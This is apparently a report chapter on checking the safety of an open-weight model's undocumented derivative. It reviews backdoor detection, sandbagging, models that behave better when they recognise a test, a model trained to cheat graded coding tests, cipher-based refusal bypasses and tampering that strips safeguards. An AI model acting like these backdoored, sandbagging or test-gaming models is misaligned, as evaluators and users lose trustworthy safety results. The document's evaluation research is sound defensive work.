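*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that planted conditional behaviour could survive standard safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) tested a more targeted remedy on Qwen3-8B, set up to use tools for tasks such as email and banking. The defender doesn't know the original trigger, so they add a second one with a known response and then train the model to ignore the new trigger, hoping that the original will stop working as well.

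In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new response instead of its own. After the second step, the original behaviour followed its trigger less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In models with several planted behaviours, the first step erased only about 36% of the behaviours.

These results are more encouraging than the 2024 ones, but they come from one model with 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues could check whether the remedy had worked because they knew the original triggers. Without that knowledge, the company could not tell whether its copy resembled the 35 successes or the 5 failures. The treated copy would also be a new derivative, so the company would have to repeat its other safety tests on it.

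### Searching with only the suspect model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked what evaluators can find if they have a model's weights and know which behaviour worries them, but have no training data or clean model for comparison. They built about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with planted triggers.

Three automated methods for finding inputs that set off the behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method tried candidate triggers one by one and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger in the list of candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens.

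The experiment therefore shows that evaluators can recognise a trigger once they try it, but testing enough candidates to include the trigger may be impractical. Testing 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million replies. Testing every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 15 million replies, and there are 10 billion two-token phrases. Some triggers in the benchmark were topics or styles of writing, which a list of tokens can't cover.

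The poisoned models often became easier to jailbreak in general, which Hughes and colleagues consider a useful warning sign. It would be a weak sign for the company, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studies models poisoned to misbehave on one kind of task. Its method ranks the tasks that might be affected, then checks the model's replies. The study apparently included 108 poisoned models from each of two families, Llama and Qwen. The method identified the right task for 56 Llama models and a wrong one for 1. For Qwen, it identified the right task for 61 models and a wrong one for 20. Many of the misses may be less serious than they look, because the poisoning had a strong effect in only 53 of the Llama models and 49 of the Qwen models.

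The method also flagged 1 of 30 clean models in one set, and 1 or 2 of 48 in another, depending on the random seed. An evaluator with one suspicious model can tolerate a false-positive rate of 2 to 4% because they can investigate further. But a repository that screened a million models at that rate would flag tens of thousands of clean ones.

### What the parent's weights add

The company has both its copy and the parent, so it can look for triggers in the difference between their weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to monitor a model while people use it.

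1. For two weight matrices in each layer, they subtract the parent's values from the derivative's.
2. They find the 20 directions in each matrix along which the fine-tuning most changed what the layer writes into the model's internal signals.
3. As ordinary messages arrive, the monitor records how closely the internal signals line up with each direction, and keeps the lowest and highest values.
4. If a new message produces a value outside the recorded range, the monitor flags it.

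If the values for one direction have stayed between −0.1 and 0.2 over thousands of messages and a message that mentions the town produces 0.6, the monitor flags that message even though nobody programmed the software to look for the town.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more messages. If messages arrive in random order, the nth one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.26% after a million messages.

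The researchers tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, one of which consisted of five versions of Llama-2-7B. In six of the nine, the monitor flagged every reply that followed a trigger. In the others it flagged 99.8%, 93.3% and 66.7%. (The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% in its table.) The false-positive rate was below 1% in every case.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the worst result to trigger words that were common in the ordinary messages, so the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. The company would face the same problem if its customers mentioned the town during the first weeks of monitoring.

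Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would give a company with 10,000 messages a day about 50 false alarms daily. If the trigger appeared once a day and was flagged, somebody would have to read about 51 messages to find the one real case.

Comparing the derivative with its parent makes the method much more reliable. When the researchers analysed the derivative's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Even with the parent, the monitor can catch a trigger only when it appears in a message, so it cannot rule out triggers before a model is released.

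### Looking for the behaviour before release

An evaluator can also try to identify the hidden behaviour from the differences between the models, without waiting for the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on five planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a harder-to-detect variant of each of the resulting six models, giving 12 settings.

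Each method ranks about 72,500 words by how strongly the difference between the models points to them. A method's score is the rank it gives to a word that describes the hidden behaviour. For a model that talks about whales when triggered, a good method ranks "whale" near the top. The best method, which translates differences in the weights into words, ranked a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

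The researchers already knew which word to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates. An evaluator reading the best method's list for the whale model would see "whale" first, followed by "the", "for" and some single letters, and would still have to decide whether "whale" was a sign of trouble. A model legitimately fine-tuned for a whale-watching business would probably produce a similar list.

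To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked words associated with the behaviour high in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and its control models also produced words associated with refusal. In one version, these words ranked as high as in the backdoored model. Without the control, an evaluator could have mistaken a general change in refusals for evidence of a trigger.

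Diff Mining, which compares token scores, ranked a suitable word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It ranked one only 116th for a model that disparaged one public figure, and it did not find the refusal words for harmful compliance. These results are less favourable than the paper's conclusion that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors.

The harder variants show why an evaluator should use more than one method. When the researchers trained the whale model to show no trace of the change on ordinary prompts, Diff Mining ranked the whale words 8,582nd, down from 1st, while the best weight method still ranked them first. In two other variants, the researchers hid the change from the weight comparison instead, and the best weight method ranked the words 101st and 261st, while Diff Mining ranked them first both times.

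All of these backdoors may have been unusually easy to find, because 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the planted behaviour. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, legitimate changes could hide the backdoor.

The researchers also searched for the triggers. For three of the five backdoors, their method ranked a trigger word first or second in the whole vocabulary. But it also ranked the same words high in the control models, which had seen them during training without learning any harmful response. An evaluator therefore can't use the ranking to confirm that a word is a trigger, but can use it to choose which words to test. Testing 100 candidate words on 150 prompts each would take 15,000 replies instead of millions.

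### Using a clean relative instead of the parent

If the company could not confirm the parent, it could try the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). This method requires access to the suspect model's activations and a publicly available model that the evaluator trusts. The trusted model does not have to be the exact parent.

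The evaluator trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The evaluator then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

One test model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts didn't express the obsession that set off the behaviour. Prompts about obsessions with other fictional franchises also scored unusually high.

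This spread to related prompts makes the sampling problem much easier. Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs contains the trigger, but 1 in 100 is a related message that also raises the score. The chance that 1,000 random inputs include none of these messages is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The evaluator would still have to notice what the high-scoring prompts had in common.

The experiments covered 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored far beyond the threshold for the top 5% of ordinary prompts. The method worked much worse on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, where its ranking was barely better than random.

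Haselhorst and colleagues report rankings, not detection error rates. An evaluator who investigated every group in the top 5% would examine about 26 of the 518 groups, even for a clean model. The method is also unlikely to lead an evaluator to a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics. Two independently trained models may also disagree about sensitive requests simply because their developers taught them to refuse in different ways.

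### What the training data add

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides stronger evidence for the value of records. The researchers used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether someone had fine-tuned a model for harmful use. The agent audited 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, of which eight were harmful and five were harmless. For each combination of tools, it audited every model 20 times and gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

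The table shows how many audits of harmful models the agent got right. The percentages in the headings are the rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
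| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Questions, training data and a benchmark the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

When the agent could only question the models, its detection rate was 1.4%. Giving it the training data as well raised the rate to 20.3%, mainly because the data suggested which conditions to test. One model answered harmful requests only when they were in a cipher, so a benchmark in plain English would have missed the behaviour. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, asked a dangerous question in it and got a dangerous answer.

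The table can't show exactly how much the data added to the other tools, because the researchers did not report a run with questions and a benchmark but no data. Data alone did slightly better than data with questions, so extra access did not always help.

The estimates at a 1% false positive rate are fragile because they rest on 100 audits of five harmless models, where 1% is a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining audits may help. A second agent that reviewed ten audits, with access to questions and data, detected 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A more capable agent than Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, might also do better with the same tools.

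Some harmful training data look harmless even to a careful reader. Egler and colleagues tested an attack that trained a model on number sequences produced by a misaligned model, and the agent detected this attack less often than any other. Some of the agent's false alarms revealed real problems. For example, a seemingly harmless fine-tune on a language with few training texts had made the model occasionally fail to refuse harmful requests.

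### Training on the test

A good score can also mislead without any trigger if the stranger's training data included the developer's 400 prompts. This may happen by accident, since benchmarks circulate online and people collect training data from the same places.

With the training data, the company could search for the 400 prompts directly. An exact search would miss paraphrases and translations, so the company would also have to look for close matches.

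Without the data, the company can write new prompts of the same kind and compare the results. Suppose it runs the 400 old prompts and 400 equally difficult new ones, and decides to suspect contamination if it gets at least five harmful replies, all to new prompts. If there were no contamination, each harmful reply would be equally likely to come from either set. Five would all come from the new set with probability (1/2)⁵, so the false-positive rate is at most about 3%.

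The true-positive rate depends on how often the copy misbehaves on new prompts. If it refuses all the old ones and gives harmful replies to 3% of the new ones, the company will detect the difference about 99% of the time. If the rate on new prompts is 1%, the company will detect it only 37% of the time. Detecting low failure rates reliably takes many more new prompts. The two sets also have to be comparable, because a gap could otherwise mean only that the new prompts are harder. Running both sets on the parent helps check whether they are.

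Another way to check for contamination uses the order of the test items. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order, then repeats this for 999 random orders. If the model has never seen the benchmark, the published order is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of it doing so is 1 in 1,000. This method requires access to token probabilities, and it may miss contamination if whoever trained the model shuffled the items first.

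### Models that do badly on purpose

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is the reassuring result. A model can score low because it is unable to help with a cyberattack, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Somebody could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety review.

The activation-matching method flagged one such model, a version of Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions at close to chance level unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluation prompts didn't contain the password, but the group about multiple-choice questions still stood out strongly, so an evaluator could have seen without the password that the model handled such questions unusually. One model isn't enough to estimate how often the method would miss sandbagging or flag it wrongly.

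Haselhorst and colleagues describe three other approaches. In the first, the evaluator asks the same questions in a test-like and a casual form and compares the answers. In the second, the evaluator adds random noise to the weights or activations. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that it has disrupted something that was suppressing the model's performance. In the third, the evaluator reads the model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform, but models can underperform without revealing it there. For all three, the evaluator first has to guess which ability the model might be hiding.

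The company could also train its copy briefly on correct answers to some of the questions and then test it on others, because fine-tuning that suppresses an ability often doesn't remove it. A sudden jump to the parent's level would suggest that the copy already had the ability. A small improvement would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something new.

Auditors did badly in the contest that mixed underperforming models with harmless decoys. They risk accusing harmless models, because many models do badly on a task for ordinary reasons, including damage from compression.

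### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more safely when a prompt looks like a test. Standard safety prompts are often short, blunt and unlike what customers write, so a model could learn to distinguish them from real requests even if nobody intended it to.

The company can look for such behaviour by writing each request in two forms. Suppose it writes 500 harmful requests, each once in the style of a benchmark and once as part of a realistic conversation. The copy refuses only the benchmark version in 30 cases and only the realistic version in 10. If the form made no difference, a split of at least 30 to 10 in that direction would occur about 0.1% of the time.

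Such a result would show that the form affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model recognises tests. Measured safety can differ between response formats for other reasons, and a harmful request may be harder to spot in a long conversation. The company should therefore test the parent in both forms too. If the parent shows the same gap, the stranger's fine-tuning probably didn't cause it, although the benchmark score would still overstate how safely the copy behaves with customers.

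Activation matching has also flagged a version of OLMo trained to cheat on automatically graded coding tests. The prompts that disclosed grading criteria ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. But almost all of the model's later training had involved such prompts, so the high score may reflect the subject of the training more than the cheating. To separate the two, an evaluator would need a control model trained to solve the same coding tasks without cheating.

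## Can evaluators estimate the effect by making similar changes themselves?

Because the company has the parent's files, it can fine-tune and compress the parent in several ways and measure how much the safety results change. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. They vary an assumption they cannot check, in this case the copy's history, and see whether the conclusion changes.

1. The company lists histories that fit the surviving records.
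2. It applies each history to the parent several times, with different random seeds.
3. It runs the same safety tests on every resulting model and on the untouched parent.
4. It reports the spread of the results as well as the average, next to the list of histories.

Even poor records narrow the list of changes to try. Suppose a provenance test has confirmed the parent model, the files show that the 4-bit build was made with GPTQ, and a model diff returned the words "stocks" and "invest". The company still doesn't know the training data, the seed or the sample text that GPTQ used to choose its rounded values. It can try public datasets about money, or texts selected by the methods for finding substitutes for missing training data.

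### A design with 18 builds

The company trains the parent on three datasets: general questions and answers, sound advice about savings, and reckless advice about savings. It uses three seeds for each dataset, which gives nine fine-tuned models. It then makes two compressed versions of each model with GPTQ, one using web pages as the sample text and the other using financial news.

All 18 builds receive the same 1,000 harmful requests. Each pair of invented figures below gives the percentage of harmful replies, first for the build made with web pages and then for the one made with financial news.

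| Training data | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1.4 / 1.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Sound advice | 1.7 / 2.3 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Reckless advice | 4.6 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.8 / 9.2 | 7.0 |

With only one seed per dataset, the company could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Training on sound advice did more damage on average, but the third model trained on general questions did worse than the first one trained on sound advice.

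To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed, the company first averages each pair. Within a row, the remaining differences come from the seed. The variances of the three rows are 0.25, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.75. The variance of the three dataset averages (2, 3 and 7) is 7, but some of that is also luck, because each average rests on only three seeds. The company subtracts that part:

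variance due to the data = 7 − 1.75/3 ≈ 6.4

Taking square roots gives a typical change in the rate of about 2.5 percentage points from the choice of data and about 1.3 from the seed. The columns have no such meaning, because the first seed in one row is unrelated to the first seed in another.

Across the nine pairs, the rate was on average 0.2 points higher when the sample text was financial news, with a standard error of 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference had been clear, the company could have looked for the cause by adding builds with artificial rounding errors.

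Some of the apparent effect of the seed is noise in the test. Chance in individual replies contributes about 0.2 to the variance of 1.75 with 1,000 requests, and would contribute about 0.5 with the parent developer's 400 prompts. Three seeds per dataset are also very few, and the seed mattered four times as much for reckless advice as for general questions, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

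### How to read the spread

The rates run from 1.4% to 9.2%, but this range is not a confidence interval, because the company chose the datasets. Without the reckless-advice dataset, the highest rate would be 4.2%. With a fourth dataset designed to remove refusals, the highest rate could be close to 100%. Readers therefore need the list of histories that produced the rates to interpret the range.

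The company can also test its own copy on the 1,000 requests, which gives much better evidence about how the copy handles them than the re-enacted builds do. The builds are more useful for choosing further tests. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies to 2.5% of the requests. That rate best fits training on general questions or sound advice, but three seeds are too few to rule out training on reckless advice. If all the reckless builds and none of the others give dangerous answers to ordinary questions about savings, the company can put those questions to its copy next.

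Re-enactment can also help someone who can access a derivative model only through a provider that prohibits benchmarking. If the parent model is open, they can at least modify it in the ways they suspect the derivative was modified and measure the effect.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

When the list of plausible histories is too long, evaluators can instead try to estimate how dangerous any later modification could make a model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

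Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was within noise of the best open models of the time or slightly ahead. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser better.

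The cybersecurity training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The tests used a near-final snapshot, not the released one, so even this study leaves a small gap in the record connecting the tested model to the released one.

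Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case, including small training sets and simple tools. They did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their finding that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But they warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

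METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for "High". o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so "below o3" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for "High".

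METR's review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the weights. This matters because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one modified version can spread to many users. The stranger who made the company's copy may have had little skill and started from someone else's work.

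### Tampering as a test method

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether modifying a model reveals more than prompting it does. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, a process called unlearning. They attacked each version with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, removing weights and altering the model's internal signals.

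In one version, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology had fallen from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning for 16 training steps or fewer recovered more than 30 percentage points in every version that had remained generally useful.

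The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a further prompt attack, which the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can give cautious estimates of how a model would respond to untried prompts. But on the original Llama model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. All the models also derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

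In *TamperBench*, a successor that covers more models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and tampering method, for a total of 7,560 trials. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the search could pick broken models. One version of Qwen3-8B seemed very harmful, but its accuracy on the test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

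The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether replies are compliant, specific and convincing. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including five that researchers had trained to resist attacks. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so these larger models were no safer. Training on harmless data did less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after its worst harmless fine-tunes, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

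The highest of 40 results is the right figure for an attacker who can also make 40 attempts and keep the best. It overstates what one careless fine-tune would do, partly because the maximum includes luck. If luck alone produced a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the company's design, the highest of 40 otherwise identical runs would be about 2.8 points above the average. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the highest-scoring configuration with new seeds.

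### Is the worst case really an upper limit?

Che and colleagues argue that the worst behaviour a tester finds with prompts is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do, because an untested prompt might produce something worse. The same reasoning applies to modifications: if a tester fine-tunes a model in 40 ways, a different modification might still produce worse behaviour than any of those 40.

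Hossain and colleagues' tests of defences show how much the assumed effort matters. One defence, Booster, trains a model to resist later harmful fine-tuning. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the defences in that experiment kept the score below 0.82. An evaluator who had tried only the weak attack would have greatly underestimated the worst case. The choice of attack also matters, because the attack that most often did the most damage did so for only 14 of the 21 models.

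Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that misuse evaluations often leave the assumed attacker vague. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. Readers would then at least know which attackers the estimate covers.

Evaluators also have no standard set of modifications to try. Casper and colleagues note that most tampering research concentrates on fine-tuning, although merging, distillation and quantisation can also weaken safety behaviour. They add that trying every attack would take too many resources. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

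### When a worst-case estimate can replace a record

Even with those limits, a worst-case estimate can make a missing record matter less. Suppose the company worries that its copy could help with a cyberattack. The parent scores 30% on a relevant test, and the company would be concerned at 60%. If a skilled team fine-tunes the parent to score as high as possible and reaches only 38%, a stranger with less skill and money probably stayed below 60%, whatever data they used. If the team reaches 65%, the company needs to know what the stranger did.

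This argument applies only to changes that start from the parent. If the stranger merged the parent with a more capable model, the team's 38% would be little evidence of what the copy can do. The company can reduce this problem by having the team fine-tune the copy itself, which already contains whatever the stranger added. That would also help reveal an ability that stays hidden in ordinary tests.

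For refusals, a worst-case test of the parent model is nearly useless as a substitute for records, because it can't show whether the stranger actually removed safeguards. The company already knows that the stranger could have removed most of them, since attackers could do so with every model that Hossain and colleagues tested.

A worst-case estimate is also little help in predicting what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. Two copies could reach the same 38% after intensive fine-tuning even if only one of them gives reckless advice to ordinary customers. Fine-tuning a copy to bring out its abilities may also overwrite the behaviour the company wants to observe, so the company has to look for unprompted behaviour in a copy that hasn't had this fine-tuning.

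Re-enactment is more useful for studying behaviour that appears without a trigger, because each build shows how one kind of training changes ordinary replies. But it cannot reproduce a trigger that the company doesn't know about. If the copy's trigger were the name of a particular town, the company could train many versions of the parent on financial advice and none would react to that name.

The company can test its search methods by planting triggers itself. If it plants a different trigger in each of 20 copies of the model and finds 15 of them, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. That rate applies to triggers like the ones it planted, and a stranger who wanted to avoid detection would have had reason to choose a different kind.

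## How far should existing safety results be discounted?

Suppose the company puts 100 harmful requests to its 4-bit copy and gets 6 harmful replies. It also has the parent developer's result of 4 in 400. If the stranger's changes didn't affect how the model handles such requests, the company can pool the two results to get 10 in 500, or 2%. If the changes made the parent's result irrelevant, the company has only its own 6%. The parent's result could easily be partly relevant. Medical statisticians often face the same problem when they want to use an earlier trial that is similar to the current one but not identical.

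### Counting an old test as part of its sample

Ibrahim and Chen proposed one solution, the power prior, in 2000. The analyst chooses a discount weight, a, between 0 and 1. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the probability that 4 particular replies are harmful and the other 396 are harmless is p⁴(1 − p)³⁹⁶. The analyst raises this expression to the power a, which has the same effect as shrinking the sample to 4a harmful replies in 400a. At a = 0.1, the parent's result counts as 0.4 harmful replies in 40. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same calculation to add the results of a drug trial in adults, at half weight, to those of a trial in children.

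The company also needs a starting assumption about p. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before any testing. It has the effect of adding one harmful and one harmless reply to the data, so the estimate is

estimated rate = (1 + 4a + 6) / (2 + 400a + 100)

| Weight a | The parent's result counts as | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 400 | 2.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
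| 0.5 | 2 in 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 in 40 | 5.2% | 2.2% to 9.4% |
| 0 | nothing | 6.9% | 2.8% to 12.5% |

If the company will accept a rate of at most 5%, whether the copy passes depends on the weight. At full weight the whole interval is below 5%, while at a weight of 0.1 even the estimate is above it. The upper end of the interval drops below 5% only once the weight is a little over 0.5. Anyone who wants the copy to pass could pick a weight of 0.6 after seeing the results, so the company should choose the weight and write down its reasons before it runs its own test. A badly chosen fixed weight can bias the estimate and produce too many false positives (*Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials*, 2026), which here would mean accepting unsafe copies.

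Regulators accept this kind of borrowing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples in its nonbinding draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, supporting analyses of a trial in children borrowed data from adults. The reviewers first concluded that the disease works similarly in both groups, although it progresses differently. The company has no comparable reason to think that its copy works like the parent, because it doesn't know what the stranger did.

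### Choosing the weight

For a long time there was no formula for the best weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives one for an analyst who wants to predict new results as accurately as possible. When the only unknown is a single rate, it is

a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

N is the size of the old test, and D measures how far apart the old rate p₀ and the new rate p are:

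D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to the company's case, assuming that the parent's true rate is exactly 1%.

| Copy's true rate | Best weight | The 400 old tests count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 400 |
| 1.5% | 0.57 | 226 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 114 |
| 3% | 0.12 | 48 |
| 6% | 0.036 | 14 |

Running more tests on the parent hardly helps if its rate differs from the copy's. With rates of 1% and 6%, the parent's tests count as at most 1/(2D), or about 15, tests of the copy, even if the developer had run 40,000 prompts.

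The formula requires the copy's true rate, which the company is trying to estimate, but Reznik shows that a rough guess is good enough because the accuracy of the predictions changes little near the best weight. By Reznik's formula, a weight ten times too high reduces accuracy nearly five times as much as one ten times too low, so a company that is unsure should choose the lower weight. It should also apply that weight to all 400 old tests instead of using only the 14 that seem most relevant, since discounting the full set gives better predictions than giving full weight to a subset of the same effective size.

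The company could instead treat the weight as unknown and estimate it from the two sets of results. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that as the data accumulate, the estimated weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they match perfectly. Reznik considers only the second result a defect. When the rates differ, the best weight should shrink as the old test grows, and the number of old tests it represents levels off instead of vanishing.

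*From priors to performance* (2026) describes another adaptive method, which mixes an informative prior with a vague one and lets the new data change the weight on each. In a simple version, the company starts with a 50% probability that the copy has the same rate as the parent and a 50% probability that the parent's result is irrelevant. After 6 harmful replies in 100, the probability that the rates are the same falls to 29%, and the estimated rate for the copy is 5.5%. If the company had found 1 harmful reply in 100, that probability would have risen to 97%. These figures also depend on how vague the second prior is. A uniform prior spreads its probability over rates as high as 100%, so it gives little probability to any particular result, which favours the hypothesis that the rates are the same.

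An evaluator could base the weight given to existing safety results on the quality of the model's modification records. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a precedent from medicine. Spiegelhalter and Best gave randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2, based solely on the study's design. An evaluator could similarly give 1 to a model with a full history, 0.5 to one with a partial history and 0.2 to one with none. Such a scale would at least be hard to adjust after the results came in.

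Poor documentation doesn't show how much a model has changed. An 8-bit copy with an empty model card may behave almost exactly like its parent, while a model whose card fully describes how someone removed its refusals will not. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) object to quality scores on similar grounds in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. They argue that many of the items in a score may have nothing to do with bias, and that the score ignores the direction of the bias.

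### Which way did the change push?

The power prior has the same weakness. In the company's example, the estimate rises from 2.2% to 6.9% as the weight falls, entirely because the company's own test gains influence. Without that test, the most probable rate would be 1% at every weight above zero, while the 95% interval would widen from about 0.4–2.5% at full weight to about 0.2–10% at a weight of 0.1. Lowering the weight therefore adds uncertainty about the existing result, but it can't represent a belief that the copy is probably worse than the parent.

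*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026) gives the resulting bias, before any correction, as the old data's share of the combined sample multiplied by the difference between the true rates. If the copy's true rate is 6% and the parent's is 1%, pooling all the data at full weight makes the estimate 4 percentage points too low on average, because the parent's data makes up 400/500 of the sample. Giving the parent's data a weight of 0.1 reduces its share to 40/140 and the bias to 1.4 points.

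To correct for this, Kimura and Tamano ask the analyst to state the largest plausible difference and then allow for the worst case. If the company could defend a limit of 3 points, it would add 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to the pooled estimate of 2%, giving 4.4%. The limit is hard to defend, however. An analyst who wants protection against every possible difference has to set the weight to zero.

A shift term represents the change directly. The company can write

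odds for the copy = odds for the parent × k

where the odds are the harmful replies divided by the harmless ones, and k comes from a reference class of comparable changes. Odds are better than percentage points for this purpose because a model that starts at 1% can't fall by 2 points. Turner and colleagues make a similar distinction between additive biases, which are the same size whatever the true effect, and proportional ones, which grow with it.

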